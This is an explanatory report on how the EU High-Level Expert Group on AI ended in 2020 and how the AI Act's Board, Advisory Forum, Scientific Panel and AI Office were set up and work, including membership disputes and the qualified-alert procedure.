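# The end of the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and the bodies that followed it

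## How the expert group ended in 2020 and what it left behind

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary panel of 52 people that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive body, from June 2018 to July 2020. It wrote the EU's first ethics guidelines for AI and a set of policy recommendations. It had no legal powers, and the Commission was free to ignore its advice. When its mandate ended, no single body replaced it. Four years later, the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) created three standing bodies: an AI Board of member-state representatives, an Advisory Forum of stakeholders and a Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Act also gave a legal role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products.

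### Mandate and members

The group came out of the Commission's first AI strategy, of April 2018. In a survey of early EU policy on AI, Stix (2021) describes the expert group and the European AI Alliance as two groups that helped the Commission carry out that strategy. The Alliance was an online forum where any EU citizen could comment on AI policy, and the expert group was to steer it.

The group's entry in the Commission's register of expert groups, available through EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), classes it as "Informal, Temporary". In the Commission's usage, "informal" means that a department set the group up without a formal Commission decision. The group's tasks were to propose ethics guidelines, recommend medium- and long-term policy, and help the Commission reach a wider public through the Alliance. The entry also mentions help with preparing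 legislative proposals, which is relevant to the complaints members made in 2020. Candidates applied through an open call from 9 March to 9 April 2018. *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*, by Sioli, then the Commission's director for AI, says that the Finnish technology executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä became chair at the first meeting, on 27 June, and that the members split into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for policy and investment.

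Much of the later criticism concerned the group's membership. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), himself a member, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society in *AI at the Service of Society*, his slides for an event at the European Parliament. He counted only four philosophers. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, added the lobbying associations to the companies and counted 26 industry members, exactly half the group. They pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, through its own AI expert, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. No academic specialist in data protection was a member.

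### The four deliverables

The group produced four documents. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019) set out the requirements an AI system should meet to deserve trust. The *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (June 2019) made 33 recommendations to the EU institutions and member states. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI, July 2020) turned the Guidelines into a checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems. The *Sectoral Considerations* (July 2020) explored how the recommendations might work in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things.

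The Guidelines had by far the longest afterlife. They rest on seven requirements:

1. human agency, with people able to oversee the system
2. technical robustness, which includes safety
3. privacy and sound governance of data
4. transparency
5. fairness, which covers diversity and non-discrimination
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability

Other ethics codes of the time covered similar ground, but Klöver and Fanta found these guidelines unusually concrete. Under the Guidelines, for example, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive impact on their lives. But a company that ignored the Guidelines faced no legal consequences.

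### The closure in July 2020

The group presented its first two documents at the first European AI Alliance Assembly in June 2019, and the European Commission then extended the group's mandate by one year. The extra year was for testing the draft assessment list at the end of the Guidelines. On 26 June 2019 the group launched a pilot for organisations to try the list, as Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) reported. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

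The group presented the revised list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager praised the experts' "hard work", according to Agence Europe's *Publication of final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Sectoral Considerations followed on 23 July. The same day, DIGITALEUROPE announced in *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) that the two publications concluded the group's mandate.

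No official reason for the decision not to renew the group has come to light. The European Commission's page on the group links the end of the mandate to the last two deliverables and gives no further explanation. The most likely explanation is that the group was temporary from the start, it had finished its assigned work, and the Commission had already moved on to preparing a law. In February 2020, five months before the mandate ended, the Commission had published its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a consultation document on possible legislation.

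Some members saw that White Paper as a sign of how little they counted. About two months later, Metzinger and another member, the University of Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, criticized the Commission in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They wrote that it had published the White Paper without waiting for the group's final results or sending members a copy, so they read about it in the press. They also wrote that it had passed over their proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

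DIGITALEUROPE took the opposite view and said both the Guidelines and the Recommendations had influenced the White Paper. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the White Paper kept the vocabulary of trustworthiness and a risk-based approach, which industry favoured, but dropped the investment in ethics that the philosophers cared about most.

### Metzinger and "ethics washing"

Metzinger had made a more serious charge a year earlier. In his slides for the Parliament he defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His main evidence was the removal of "red lines" from the group's text. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops their list included research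 on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and refers to "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh up and document.

Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told the same journalists that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DIGITALEUROPE, had done the most to remove the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The closest she came to a reply was when the group closed and she said that the work had not always been simple, but that a "diverse group of experts from industry and civil society" had made great progress. She added that involving the key actors early was crucial to good policy.

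In an April 2019 op-ed for *Der Tagesspiegel*, available in extracts as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the Guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. He also objected to their central concept, trustworthy AI, arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that an untrustworthy company with robust AI will do harm more effectively. The mathematician Olle Häggström shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics* (2019), but he was not a neutral observer, as he had helped Metzinger with draft passages that the group left out. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported that Metzinger wanted universities to take the debate out of industry's hands.

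The deletion of the red lines is documented, but the account of who forced it comes from members who lost the argument. Metzinger also regretted the removal of a section he and others had written on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control or become conscious. Industry pressure does not explain that cut. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in. A footnote survived, with the remark that many members thought such scenarios unrealistic.

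Klöver and Fanta reported that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the Guidelines late. This delayed the discussion by some months, but the Commission still proposed binding rules in April 2021, two years after the Guidelines. Part of Metzinger's list also came back. In June 2019 the group itself recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. This is the first highlight in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation founded by members of the group. According to *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021), the 2021 proposal would have prohibited general-purpose social scoring and the real-time biometric identification of people in public spaces for law enforcement. It would also have required chatbots to disclose that they are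 machines. The final Act allows the police some exceptions on biometric identification. It does not cover autonomous weapons, another item on Metzinger's list, because it does not apply to military uses.

### Veale on the policy recommendations

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London who was outside the group, criticised its second document. He found significant deficits in how the group framed the problems and in whose expertise it drew on. He also faulted it for failing to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy. This criticism is broader than a complaint about missing prohibitions, because advice that treats AI as a set of products, each more or less trustworthy, can ignore the question of which companies own the data and computing systems that everyone else depends on.

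Some of this criticism had support inside the group. Fanny Hidvegi, a member from the digital rights organisation Access Now, called the recommendations too vague on "safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" in Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*. The recommendations did, however, touch on corporate power in places, and the ALLAI summary lists action against the commercial surveillance of individuals among the highlights. The group is not known to have replied to Veale as a body, and it had only six months left when his article appeared.

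### What survived

The seven requirements nearly became a binding part of the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an article requiring everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, taken almost word for word from the Guidelines. The member state governments' version had no such article, and the final compromise moved the principles to recital 27.

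A recital is part of a law's preamble, which helps courts and authorities interpret the articles but creates no duties of its own. In recital 27, the legislators named the expert group, listed all seven principles, described them as non-binding, and said that they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct under the Act. Article 95 requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, and the first element it lists that such codes may include is the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

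The Guidelines also have a less visible legacy in the binding rules. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems include data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which all have close counterparts among the Guidelines' seven requirements. The high-risk requirements don't cover environmental well-being, which appears in Article 95 as a voluntary commitment for companies. Mökander and colleagues trace the 2021 proposal directly back to the Guidelines through the White Paper, although one of the four, Floridi, sat on the expert group.

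ALTAI's status has not changed since 2020. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that the list was not mandatory, that organisations could add or skip questions to suit their sector, and that there was no certification scheme through which a company could show it had done the work. A completed ALTAI does not count as proof of compliance with the AI Act either. In May 2025 the European Commission still offered the list as a PDF and as a "prototype" web tool.

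The European AI Alliance, which the expert group had steered, continued after the group ended. It had begun in 2018 as a sounding board for ethics guidelines. In October 2020 more than 1,900 people joined its second assembly online to discuss the results of the White Paper consultation, and the Commission put its membership at over 4,000. Its role in policy has since changed. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, a plan to get more European companies and public bodies to use AI, introduced an Apply AI Alliance as its forum for AI providers, industry, academia and the public sector, with the aim of speeding up adoption.

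### How the successor bodies entered the law

The group's advice on governance dealt more with method than with institutions. Its June 2019 recommendations called for risk-based governance of AI and a comprehensive mapping of the EU laws that already applied to it, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. The group thus recommended a risk-based approach eight months before the White Paper, which Mökander and colleagues credit with first outlining the one used throughout the AI Act.

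The White Paper was more specific about institutions. In it, the Commission proposed a European framework for cooperation between national authorities, asked for the widest possible participation by stakeholders, and suggested that a committee of experts could assist it. These proposals outlined all three later bodies, though only in a few sentences of a consultation document.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 kept little of that outline. It provided for a single new body, a European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor and chaired by the Commission. The Board could invite outside experts and talk to interested third parties. Stakeholders and scientists had no body of their own, so the proposal contained no successor to the expert group.

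The two legislators proposed different ways to fill the gap. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its position in December 2022. That position gave the Board more independence from the Commission and required it to set up a permanent subgroup as a platform for stakeholders. It also provided for a central pool of independent experts to support enforcement. The Parliament, in its position of 14 June 2023, proposed a larger structure, an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The office would have a management board and an advisory forum that included industry, start-ups, civil society, trade unions and employers, and academia. The name and basic idea of the Advisory Forum come from that text.

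The Scientific Panel in its present form was the last of these bodies to be agreed, during the negotiations between the institutions in the second half of 2023. The 2021 proposal had contained no rules for general-purpose AI models. By late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, such rules had become the hardest part of the talks, and the negotiators decided that the Commission should enforce them centrally. The Commission lacked the technical knowledge to do this in-house. The political agreement of 9 December 2023 therefore included a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The agreement combined elements from each side. It made the AI Office part of the Commission, dropped the Parliament's independent agency, kept the Board of member states and gave the stakeholder role to the Advisory Forum.

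The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, before Parliament approved the AI Act in March and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 64 covers the AI Office, Articles 65 and 66 the Board, Article 67 the Advisory Forum and Article 68 the Scientific Panel. Article 69 gives member states access to the panel's experts.

Two years later the EU amended the Act for the first time. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk systems. It leaves Articles 65 to 68 unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026). A new paragraph in Article 64 requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's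 budget procedure. Under the new Article 69(2), a member state that calls on the panel's experts may have to pay them at the same rate as the Commission does. Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states are now to consider the needs of slightly larger companies, as well as small ones, when they encourage codes of conduct.

The larger change for the AI Office is a rewritten Article 75, which makes the Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The new Articles 75a to 75d add powers to inspect premises and impose fines.

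## The AI Board and the Advisory Forum: governments and stakeholders

Governments sit on the AI Board and stakeholders sit on the Advisory Forum. Neither body can fine a company or take a product off the market. Those powers belong to national authorities or, for general-purpose models, to the Commission.

### Who sits on the Board and who votes

Each of the 27 member states sends one representative to the Board for three years, renewable once. The law, as given on the European Commission's *Article 65* page, requires representatives to have the powers at home to contribute to the Board's tasks and to coordinate the national authorities that apply the Act. They also serve as their country's single contact point for the Board. Jean Carberry, who chaired the Board in the second half of 2026, is an assistant secretary in Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to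 a conference report by RegHorizon.

Only the 27 representatives vote. The AI Office attends without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, is an observer. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) also made Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway observers in the rules of procedure from its first meeting. Observers can join the discussion, but the chair may send them out for particular items if members ask. Moldova became an observer in June 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reported. The secretariats of two European Parliament committees had asked for observer status in March 2025. The Board put off a decision and agreed to analyse the request further, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

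Under the 2024 rules, the Board tries to reach consensus, but any member can demand a formal vote. Each member has one vote, regardless of the country's size, and a simple majority of members (14 of 27) is enough. The Board can also decide in writing, with a deadline of at least five working days. A government that doesn't answer in time counts as having agreed.

### Sub-groups and the AI Office's role

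The Act requires the Board to have two standing sub-groups, one for the market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems already on sale, and one for the notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. The Board has added more, including groups on technical standards, general-purpose models, the overlap with medical-device law, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. By March 2025 all the planned sub-groups were meeting regularly.

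A member state chairs the Board, but the AI Office provides the secretariat, drafts the agenda and minutes, and proposes what each sub-group should do. Under the 2024 rules, the Office also chairs the sub-groups, although their members may elect a co-chair. Through the Office, the Commission therefore has considerable influence over a body whose job is partly to advise the Commission. Governments can partly offset this influence, since a simple majority of Board members can force the Office to call a meeting and three member states together can ask for an item on the agenda.

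According to the March 2025 minutes, several government representatives wanted more consultation of member states and more time to comment on the Commission's drafts. Members also mentioned a shortage of resources and difficulty finding technical experts. The speakers are not named in the minutes, and the Board agreed that a member who wants a position on record has to say so during the meeting.

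### What the Board's opinions can bind

The Board has a general duty to "advise and assist", and none of its tasks lets it bind the Commission, a national authority or a company. *Article 66*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these tasks in fifteen points. Many concern coordination, such as sharing expertise, bringing national practices closer together and helping authorities train their staff. The Board can also issue recommendations and written opinions, whether or not the Commission asks for them, on subjects including codes of practice, guidelines, standards, and possible changes to the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. It gives the Commission its opinion on qualified alerts, the Scientific Panel's formal warnings about general-purpose models.

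Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites researchers who describe the AI Board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination. If two national authorities read the AI Act differently, the Board can only recommend a common reading, whereas the European Data Protection Board can settle cross-border disputes between data protection authorities with a binding decision. Marcelin also notes researchers' concern about uneven enforcement. Member states were slow to get started. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27.

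The Board's opinion has had the most practical effect on codes of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. On 1 August 2025 the Board and the Commission confirmed that the code for general-purpose models was adequate for that purpose. On 9 July 2026 they did the same for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. A code that fails this assessment is of little use to companies as evidence of compliance. The two bodies agreed both times, so it's hard to know how much the Board's view would count if it differed from the Commission's.

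The other documents the European Commission lists as endorsed by the Board are more modest. One answers common questions about how the AI Act fits with EU rules on medical devices, and three reports from the standards sub-group cover technical standards for AI.

### The tenth meeting and the elected chair

The Board met for the tenth time on 18 November 2026, in Brussels. It had met four times in each of 2025 and 2026, twice as often as its rules require. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes an agenda that consisted largely of briefings. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June, presented his plans for getting more industries to use AI. Members reviewed recent AI capabilities and incidents, and the automation of AI research. The Commission reported on support for smaller companies and on national frameworks for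 testing autonomous vehicles on real roads. Governments then compared their experience with sandboxes, AI literacy, prohibited practices and the appointment of market surveillance authorities. The chair of the Scientific Panel and a co-chair of the Advisory Forum explained how their bodies could work with the Board.

In the only decision mentioned in the Commission's account, members endorsed new rules of procedure, under which the Board will elect its chair for a two-year term. The first meeting under these rules should take place in early March 2027.

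Until then the chair has gone to whichever country held the six-month rotating presidency of the Council. The Act requires only that one of the national representatives chair. Under the 2024 rules, Hungary, Poland and Denmark were to chair in the order they held the presidency, and the Board was required to settle on a lasting method by 1 January 2026. In March 2025 one representative proposed a sub-group to review the rules, and the others agreed. The new rules came twenty months later, by which time Cyprus and Ireland had each chaired during their presidencies.

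A two-year term covers four presidencies, so the Board should gain some continuity. The change should also separate two jobs that could conflict, chairing the Board and leading the Council's negotiations. At the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), in March, Cyprus chaired the discussion of how to apply the AI Act and also reported on the Council negotiations it was leading to amend the Act. The old arrangement did give the Board first-hand news of those talks.

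### How the Commission chose the Forum

The Advisory Forum took much longer to set up. The Commission opened applications on 17 July 2025, with a deadline of 14 September, as MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025) reported. It announced the Forum's 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, on 1 June 2026, the same day it announced the Scientific Panel. ALLAI (2026) announced that they include Catelijne Muller, a former member of the expert group.

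According to the European Commission's *Article 67* page, the Forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, balance small and medium-sized companies against larger ones. The second requirement is there because a forum with many business members could still hear mostly from large companies. The Act sets no quotas for either requirement, and the Commission appoints the members.

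Five organisations have permanent seats:

- the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA)
- the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA
- the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI

These five are in addition to the 174 (FRA, 2026), so the full Forum has 179 members. The standards bodies have an interest in its work because they develop the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

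Advisory Forum members serve for two years. Article 67 allows an extension "by up to no more than four years", which could mean four extra years or four in total. The Commission describes the terms as renewable once, which makes four years in total.

### What the Forum can do

The Forum advises the Board and the Commission. It must meet at least twice a year and can set up sub-groups on particular questions. Its representatives may attend the Board's sub-groups as observers, if invited. It must publish a report on its activities each year.

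The Forum's main limitation is the wording of Article 67, which says that it may prepare opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The Board can take up a subject on its own initiative, but the Act gives the Forum no such right. If neither the Board nor the Commission wants advice on a controversial matter, Forum members can raise it in a meeting but have no clear route to a formal opinion.

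Standard-setting is one area where the Commission must consult the Forum, though it need not follow the advice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) points out that Articles 40 and 41 require consultation when the Commission prepares a request for new standards or drafts common specifications, the technical rules it can write itself when suitable standards are missing. This gives the Forum a say before engineers in the standards bodies turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones.

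### The first two meetings

The Forum first met online on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, held in Brussels and online on 16 November, members adopted its first rules of procedure and elected its first two co-chairs for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who represents non-commercial views, is deputy director of the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. Catarina Santos Nunes, who represents commercial views, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-based predictive analytics. Starkdata is much less prominent than the large firms and trade associations that critics of the expert group had worried about.

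The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and on several other EU plans, including one on cybersecurity and AI. It then presented possible subjects for the Forum's advice, which the Forum was still discussing fourteen months after applications closed. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support, or AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes both as possible work streams.

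### The criticism of the delay

Civil-society groups had complained about the slow start well before the Forum existed. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, by then head of the AI Office. They said they had asked the AI Office several times about the timetable and had not received enough information. The signatories included Amnesty International, Access Now and the consumer organisation BEUC, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) coordinated the letter. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* contains the full text.

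They argued mainly that, without the Forum, discussion of prohibited practices, high-risk systems and fundamental rights took place mostly between the AI Office and the Board. To influence it, an organisation needed contacts and experience in Brussels, which groups working with the people most affected by AI often lack. Many of these groups also have uncertain funding and can't keep staff free for a process with no dates. The letter welcomed the Commission's occasional consultations but described a permanent forum as more predictable and representative.

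The same day, ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) added the more pointed complaint that the Commission had discussed its planned changes to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives. ECNL asked the AI Office to make the Forum a priority, give a timetable, and find other ways for civil society to take part.

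The Forum's members were appointed eight and a half months after applications closed, which ECNL rounds up to nine. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (July 2026) lists guidelines on prohibited practices and high-risk systems, and the Omnibus, as work that the Forum missed in the first half of the year. The Omnibus is a much better example than the guidelines on prohibited practices. The Commission first issued those guidelines in February 2025, before it had called for applications, so a faster selection could have affected only later work on them. It proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, two months after applications closed, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 13 March 2026. The Forum, which the Act created to bring in stakeholders' views, first met five weeks before the finished law was published and had no part in this first revision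 of the Act.

Stakeholders did have other channels. The second draft of the code on labelling AI-generated content, which the Board discussed in March 2026, incorporated written comments from hundreds of participants and observers, including civil society. But such a consultation collects each group's opinions separately, and the letter also called for a place where companies and campaigners would hear each other's positions.

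The Commission seems never to have answered the letter publicly. It appointed the Forum about a month later, but it is unclear whether the letter sped up the appointments. The closest thing to a reply is the European Commission's announcement of the appointments, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the announcement, the selection also aimed for a balance of gender and geography and a suitable mix of expertise, with specialists in general-purpose AI, AI literacy and the sectors that the Act covers. This answers part of the criticism about who was selected, but it does not explain the delay.

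Some of the critics now have seats on the Forum, including Lázaro Cabrera, whose organisation signed the April letter, and Karolina Iwanska of ECNL. ECNL was still wary in July, asking whether the Forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses" and whether the Commission would treat it as a formality. It also sent the Commission suggestions for the rules of procedure.

### The share of seats

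ECNL also objected that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest. It counted 36 members, out of 174, who represent registered non-profits. Civil society had a similar share of the old expert group, where Thomas Metzinger counted 10 members out of 52.

| Count | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, civil society (Metzinger) | 10 of 52 | 19% |
| Expert group, if three of those ten were lobbying associations | 7 of 52 | 13% |
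| Forum, registered non-profits (ECNL) | 36 of 174 | 21% |
| Forum, with the five permanent members in the total | 36 of 179 | 20% |

The two categories don't match exactly, because Metzinger sorted people by the part of society they came from, while ECNL counted by legal form. Many trade associations are registered as non-profits although companies fund them and set their goals. Brejlová reported in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* that Lukáš Benzl, chair of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, has a seat on the Forum. Whether he is one of the 36 depends on how his association is registered. The number of members who speak for the public interest could therefore be lower than 36. It could also be higher, because ECNL's figure would probably not include a university researcher who works on fundamental rights.

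The older count has a similar problem. Klöver and Fanta counted three more industry members than Metzinger because they included the lobbying associations. Metzinger's three categories cover all 52 members, so he must have put those three associations under academia or civil society, probably civil society. In that case, the old group had only seven civil-society members without them, or 13%, and civil society has a larger share of the Forum, unless trade associations make up a similar part of ECNL's 36.

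Giving non-profits a fifth of the seats does not in itself break the Act's rule on balance, because the rule covers all non-commercial interests, which would normally include academics. Checking whether the rule is met would mean adding the academics to the 36 non-profit members and comparing the total with the number of members from business.

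## The Scientific Panel: independent experts on general-purpose AI

The 60 experts on the Scientific Panel work mainly on general-purpose AI models. They serve as individuals, while members of the Advisory Forum represent companies, campaign groups and other interests. Unlike the Board and the Forum, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a model. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on it.

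Under Article 68, the panel also advises the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, and helps it develop benchmarks and other tools for evaluating them. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the experts' help under Article 69. The AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the panel's capacity and whether all member states have effective access to the experts.

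### Who can be a member

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's membership rules. The panel can have at most 60 members, and the Commission decides the number for each term after consulting the Board. It chose the full 60 for the first term. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, so they cannot send a colleague in their place.

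Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists the areas, which include model evaluation, risk assessment, measurement of the computing power used in training, and "emergent" risks such as deceptive behaviour by a model. The Commission put suitable candidates it did not appoint on a reserve list, from which it can replace members who leave.

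During their term, experts may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one. The regulation limits this ban to relationships that "could affect their independence", which seems to allow a harmless contract, but the call for applications has no such exception.

Neither text excludes people who used to work for an AI company, but they must declare that work. The form covers jobs, consultancy, seats on decision-making bodies and research funding over the past five years. It also covers current investments and funding for the expert's institution. The Commission must publish the declarations. The rule is fairly lenient, but a ban on former employees would exclude some of the people who know the most advanced models best.

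### Checking the nationality rules

At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of the EU or of the three other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which are Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. For a panel of 60, that means 48 people. The European Commission's list of members gives one nationality for each expert:

| Nationality | Members |
|---|---|
| EU member states | 47 |
| Iceland and Norway | 2 |
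| Switzerland | 1 |
| Other countries | 10 |

The panel therefore meets the rule with 49 members (82%), one more than it needs. Its Swiss expert doesn't count under the regulation because Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) but not to the EEA. The European Commission's press release opening applications, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), described the rule more loosely as covering "EU or EFTA Member States", which would make the total 50.

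No country may have more than three experts, and each EU and EEA country should have at least one if a suitable candidate applies. All 27 member states have at least one expert, and seven of them (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have three. Liechtenstein has none. These rules consider only nationality, so a Swedish citizen who works in California counts as European.

### How a qualified alert works

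The panel can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for having systemic risk. It doesn't have to prove the danger first. Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* reproduces both grounds from the Act.

A model meets the Article 51 conditions if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion basic calculations) to train it. A model also meets the conditions if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission bases that decision on criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the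 training data and the number of registered users. This ground should be most useful when a developer has not disclosed the computing power it used, or when a smaller model turns out to be as capable as the largest ones.

Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. If at least three of them want a hearing with outside parties to gather evidence, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one.

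The alert then goes to a vote. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, it needs "at least a simple majority of the members of the scientific panel", rather than of the votes cast. In a full panel of 60, an alert therefore needs 31 votes in favour, however many members take part, so a vote of 25 to 15 would fail. Vacancies would lower the threshold, to 30 votes in a panel of 58.

The panel's rules of procedure could make the agreement of 31 members easier to reach. The regulation allows the rules to include a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing, and it does not exclude alerts from this procedure. The rules may also add more specific steps for issuing an alert.

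An alert must name a point of contact at the company that provides the model and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, according to the text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. It sends the alert through a secure channel and can later correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can ask the panel for more information, and the alert isn't complete until the panel supplies it. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to explain why.

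### What the Commission can do after an alert

If the AI Office wants to act, it must first inform the Board. The Commission can then demand documents and information from the company under Article 91, have the model evaluated under Article 92, or request measures under Article 93. It can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which requires the company to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

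The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out how an evaluation works. The AI Office must consult the Board before it starts. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before the Commission requests access to the model. The request can cover source code, and it must give the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, including members of the panel. If the evaluation could compromise a member's other work for the panel, someone else takes over that work.

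The Commission can do all this without an alert. Under Article 92, an alert is a particular reason to investigate systemic risks, but not a condition for doing so. An alert mainly draws the AI Office's attention to a question it might have missed or preferred to leave alone, and forces a decision within weeks.

### Requests for company documents

The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so under Article 91(3). The implementing regulation makes this a separate procedure with a lower threshold. A rapporteur, the expert in charge of a particular task, makes the request, and at least one third of the members (20 in a panel of 60) must authorise it.

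The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the request against the company's interest in protecting its trade secrets. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the company. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the Board on the requests and its decisions, so governments can see whether it keeps refusing the panel's requests.

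| | Qualified alert | Request for information |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed | Simple majority of members | One third of members |
| Votes in a panel of 60 | 31 | 20 |
| Who can start it | Members, at any time | The rapporteur for a task |
| AI Office's time to decide | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Must the AI Office give reasons for declining? | No | Yes |

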